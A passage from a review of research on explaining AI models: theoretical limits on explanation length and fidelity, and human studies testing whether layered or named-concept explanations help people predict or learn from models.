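Rao also argues that the explanation length needed for smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The proof divides the input space into a grid and stores one value per cell, so ten inputs, each divided into ten parts, require ten billion values. This shows that an explanation of that length is enough, but not that a shorter one would fail. A constant function, for example, is smooth and needs only one value. Some smooth functions do need exponential length, such as one with an unrelated bump or dip in every cell, but the additive share of 91% in the stream model suggests that real models can be much simpler.

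Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can demand unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error together. The main theorem supports this only if a single wrong case counts as more than negligible error. Rao also advises regulators to state how complex an explanation may be and how much error they will tolerate, and to vary both limits according to the explanation's purpose. This advice is sensible even without the theorem.

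*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a similar result, that four conditions cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. It suggests giving up complete faithfulness in most applications. The proof covers only perfectly faithful explanations, so it doesn't rule out a readable one that matches the predictor 99.9% of the time. The proof also doesn't account for how long programs take to run.

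Where an explanation's errors fall may matter more to someone making a decision than how many there are. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) studies linear explanations that use only a few features, and points out that one can be accurate on average but wrong for the inputs that match the feature values it mentions. Suppose an explanation mentions five yes-or-no features, and each is changed independently in half the altered copies of the input. Only 1 copy in 32 keeps all five unchanged. The explanation could be wrong about every one of those copies and still be right about 97% of the total. In the experiments, low average error usually meant that the explanation was also accurate for the copies that kept its features, though explanation methods ranked differently on the two measures.

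### Layers and names

Layers can make each step of an explanation shorter without changing its fidelity, but they often make the whole explanation longer, as they did for the train rule. If we group 64 conditions in pairs, then group the pairs, and so on, we get 63 rules with 126 conditions in total. Each rule is easy to read, but getting from the top rule to any of the original conditions takes six steps.

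The total number of conditions can shrink if several rules share a concept. Ten rules that each repeat the same five conditions contain 50 conditions. If we define the five once under a new name and use that name in all ten rules, we need only 15.

The count also depends on the reader, since a chemist can read "aromatic ring" as one condition while others need its definition. The recipe theories with components look short because the count excludes the components' definitions. A cook needs no definition of "dairy", but defining "component 3" takes a separate weight for every feature of a recipe.

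## Whether layered explanations help people

Grouping conditions under a new name doesn't change an explanation's fidelity, so researchers can't use fidelity scores to tell whether the grouping makes the explanation easier or harder to read and have to test it with readers instead.

### Three measures of understanding

The easiest way to measure whether an explanation helps is to ask readers to rate its clarity or usefulness, often from 1 to 5. But people can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand the model.

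Another measure is *simulatability*, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. *ConSim* (2025) describes the usual experiment. Participants learn what the task is, see examples with the model's predictions and possibly explanations, and then predict the model's outputs on new cases. Their score is the share they get right. The experiment also needs a comparison without explanations, since people can often guess a model's outputs without them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes *forward* simulation, where people predict the output for a given input and explanation, from *counterfactual* simulation, where they predict how the output responds to a change in the input. Ramamurthy and colleagues' loan-officer game for MAME tested forward simulation.

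The third measure is how well people perform the task itself. Donald Michie, who extended the train puzzle, proposed a standard for this in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that he called a learning program "weak" if it improves with data, and "strong" if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An "ultra-strong" program can teach people what it has learned, so people who see its explanations must do better on new cases than people who study only the examples.

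These measures can produce different results. Someone who learns that the husky classifier relies on snow will predict its outputs better but won't get better at recognising wolves.

### Family trees with and without "parent"

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested whether invented concepts make rules easier to use. In April 2016, 78 cognitive science students who knew some Prolog, a logic programming language, used rules for four family relations to work out which people in a family tree each relation applied to. Each relation had the meaningless name p.

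A flat definition of "great-grandparent" needs eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. With an invented concept p1, which means "parent", the definition needs only three. One rule defines a great-grandparent as a parent of a parent of a parent, and the other two define fathers and mothers as parents.

Every student saw the invented concept in two of the four problems. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw the codes q1 and q2. Some had to suggest a name for p before answering the seven questions about it, and others afterwards.

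The invented concept did not help in general. It seemed to help with "great-grandparent", where it saves the most text, but only among students who saw codes and named the relation afterwards. Their scores were about 1.6 points higher out of 7, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

The only significant result involving the invented concept was for "grandfather", where its effect depended on whether students saw words or codes. But the two printed versions of this rule have different meanings. The flat version defines a grandfather, while the version with p1 defines a parent of someone's *father*, which includes the paternal grandmother and leaves out the maternal grandfather. If the students saw the rules as printed, this comparison changed the content as well as the structure. The mismatch might also explain why only 28 students named "grandfather" correctly, compared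 with 50 for "grandparent". For the other three relations, the two versions are equivalent, so any difference in scores would have to come from the structure.

Students who recognised a relation did much better on it. On "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.8 out of 7, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.1. Stronger students may do better at both tasks, so this doesn't show that having a name caused the higher scores. Asking students to think of a name first did not generally improve their answers.

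The test also favoured the invented concept because everybody already knows what a parent is, whereas the invented feature P in the earlier train rule has no familiar name. Very skilled readers may not need the help. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly, which left almost no room for improvement.

### Named concepts can slow readers down

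Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared named concepts with the same kind of concepts written out in full. They invented aliens with food preferences or illnesses, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and wrote rules that they presented as coming from a machine learning system. An on-screen dictionary listed the foods or drugs in each category.

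Suppose several rules depend on an alien being "tired and sneezing, or dizzy". The inline version repeats this phrase in every rule that needs it, while the named version defines it once on a separate line and then uses the name. Participants used the rules to choose a suitable recommendation, check one the system had made, and decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

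The analysis covered 62 people for the recipes and 55 for the medicines. Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time, but they made correct answers about 8 seconds slower for the recipes and 13 seconds slower for the medicines. Each additional concept, named or not, added about 6 seconds. Naming had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants rated the inline versions slightly easier to use, by 0.12 points out of 5 for the recipes and 0.23 for the medicines, but only the difference for the medicines was significant after correction for the number of tests.

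This is better evidence about structure than most studies provide, because the rules had the same logical form and no real model existed that they could misrepresent. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

But the design also removed two of the main advantages of named concepts. Each question was about a different alien, so participants couldn't learn a concept once and reuse it. They also needed every concept to reach the answer, so they couldn't skip any definitions. A loan officer who already knows what "delinquency" means would skip its definition, and a self-decomposing explanation could keep it hidden until someone asked for it. Participants therefore spent the extra 8 to 13 seconds reading everything, which a layered explanation is supposed to make unnecessary.

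The participants were also unusually capable. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each experiment but excluded most of them for failing the practice questions. Named concepts might help or hurt the excluded people more than those who remained.

### When rules teach and when they get in the way

The best evidence that learned rules can teach people comes from Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They disguised the "grandparent" problem as chemistry, with made-up substances and reactions, and gave it to 43 students. Twenty-two first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the rules an ILP system had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24.

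Guessing on every question would score about 3, so many students presumably chose "don't know" before they saw the rules. This makes the improvement look larger than it would have if everyone had guessed when unsure. Practice may also have helped a little, but a separate group of 21 who saw the rules without first trying to find them still averaged 4.33.

The experiment compared having rules with having none, so it can't show whether layers help. The rules also seem to have been flat, since there were four of them, the same number as in the version of "grandparent" without the invented concept.

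An explanation can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources. All participants learned that a "pair" is two of the three places needed to win, with the third still empty. One group then practised with the correct answers, and the other also saw explanations based on rules an ILP system had learned. The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

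| Position | Learned rule | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | make the winning move | none observed |
| Win in two moves | make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | make one pair, then reach a position that wins in two moves | performance fell (p = 0.005) |

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit, because only the harm would remain significant after a simple correction for testing three kinds of position. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well.

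Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window". They propose that a rule harms learning if it is too complex for people to take in, and doesn't help if following it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly. This is plausible, but they used participants' own descriptions of their strategies in the same experiments to estimate how much people could take in. A stronger test would be to set the limit in advance and predict the results for a different game.

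The three-move rule contains the two-move rule, so a reader has to understand both. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching such rules in small parts, starting with the simplest. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) studied how the order of lessons affects learning.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) broke a strategy into parts and still found no overall benefit from explanations. They taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides 0.54. Three lessons built up to this strategy, which participants then tried on circuits, water pipes and searches through ordered lists.

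The analysis covered 144 people in three groups: 40 had no explanations, 62 had explanations that language models wrote from learned rules, and 42 had short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but this was an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup. All three groups took the same lessons in the same order, so the study tested the explanations but not whether dividing the strategy into lessons helped.

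### Hierarchical explanations of a robot

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) compared hierarchical and flat explanations of a robot's behaviour. The robot takes part in group conversations and decides whom to address and what kind of remark to make. A flat neural network chooses among all the combinations at once, while a hierarchical network makes a series of smaller choices, such as whether to address one person or everyone, whether to start a topic or respond, and whether to ask a question or make a statement.

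Nigro and colleagues explained the flat network by fitting one decision tree to its predictions. For the hierarchical network, they fitted a separate tree to each choice. The language model GPT-5.4 then turned the relevant paths through the trees into plain English.

Twenty online participants watched clips of the robot talking with two people, and each participant saw both kinds of explanation. The study tested four hypotheses:

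| Hypothesis | Hierarchical | Flat | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: people rate hierarchical explanations higher | 3.59 on a standard satisfaction scale; 4.28 on the researchers' own questions | 3.34; 4.18 | no |
| H2: people prefer them side by side | chosen 45 times out of 80 | chosen 23 times | yes (p = 0.014) |
| H3: people predict the robot better with them | no significant difference | no significant difference | no |
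| H4: people predict better with any explanation than with none | no significant difference | no significant difference | no |

In the other 12 side-by-side judgements, participants accepted both explanations 7 times and neither 5 times. Participants preferred the hierarchical explanations but did not predict the robot's behaviour any better with them. The abstract describes these explanations as "rated as more helpful", but the difference in ratings was not significant.

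The null results on prediction are weak evidence that explanations don't help. Each participant made predictions for only two clips with each kind of explanation, so the study could have missed even a fairly large benefit. The clips shown without explanations were also different from those shown with them, and may have been easier or harder. Nigro and colleagues add that several responses can be reasonable at the same point in a conversation, which makes any prediction difficult.

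The preference is also hard to interpret because the study did not hold fidelity fixed. The explanations described two different networks through different trees, and Nigro and colleagues don't report how closely the trees matched the networks. Participants had to choose the explanation that better fitted the robot's behaviour, so a flat explanation could have lost because its tree gave worse reasons rather than because it was flat.

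Participants also saw very little of the hierarchy. GPT-5.4 wrote both kinds of explanation under the same two headings, whom the robot addressed and what it decided to say, and was told to mention at most two factors. Participants may have preferred the reasons from the separate trees without noticing that the decision had levels. A better comparison would use one network and one set of trees, and present the same reasons both as a single list and as a series of choices.

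### Language models as test readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers substitute a second model for human readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains an "agent model" to predict the original model's outputs using explanations, and uses the agent's success to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. Researchers could then compare many layered versions of the same explanation at low cost.

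*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model can bypass the explanation when it predicts another model's output. If it can work out the likely answer from the input alone, a high score is weak evidence that the explanation helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human participants and language models, which at least allows a direct comparison of the two.

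Language models' ratings of explanations can also be misleading. In the circuit study, Ai and colleagues had three language models score the explanations, partly on depth and level of detail. The models gave higher scores to the machine-written explanations than to short handwritten ones from earlier experiments, even though people had learned from the handwritten ones and did not learn from the machine-written ones when tested.
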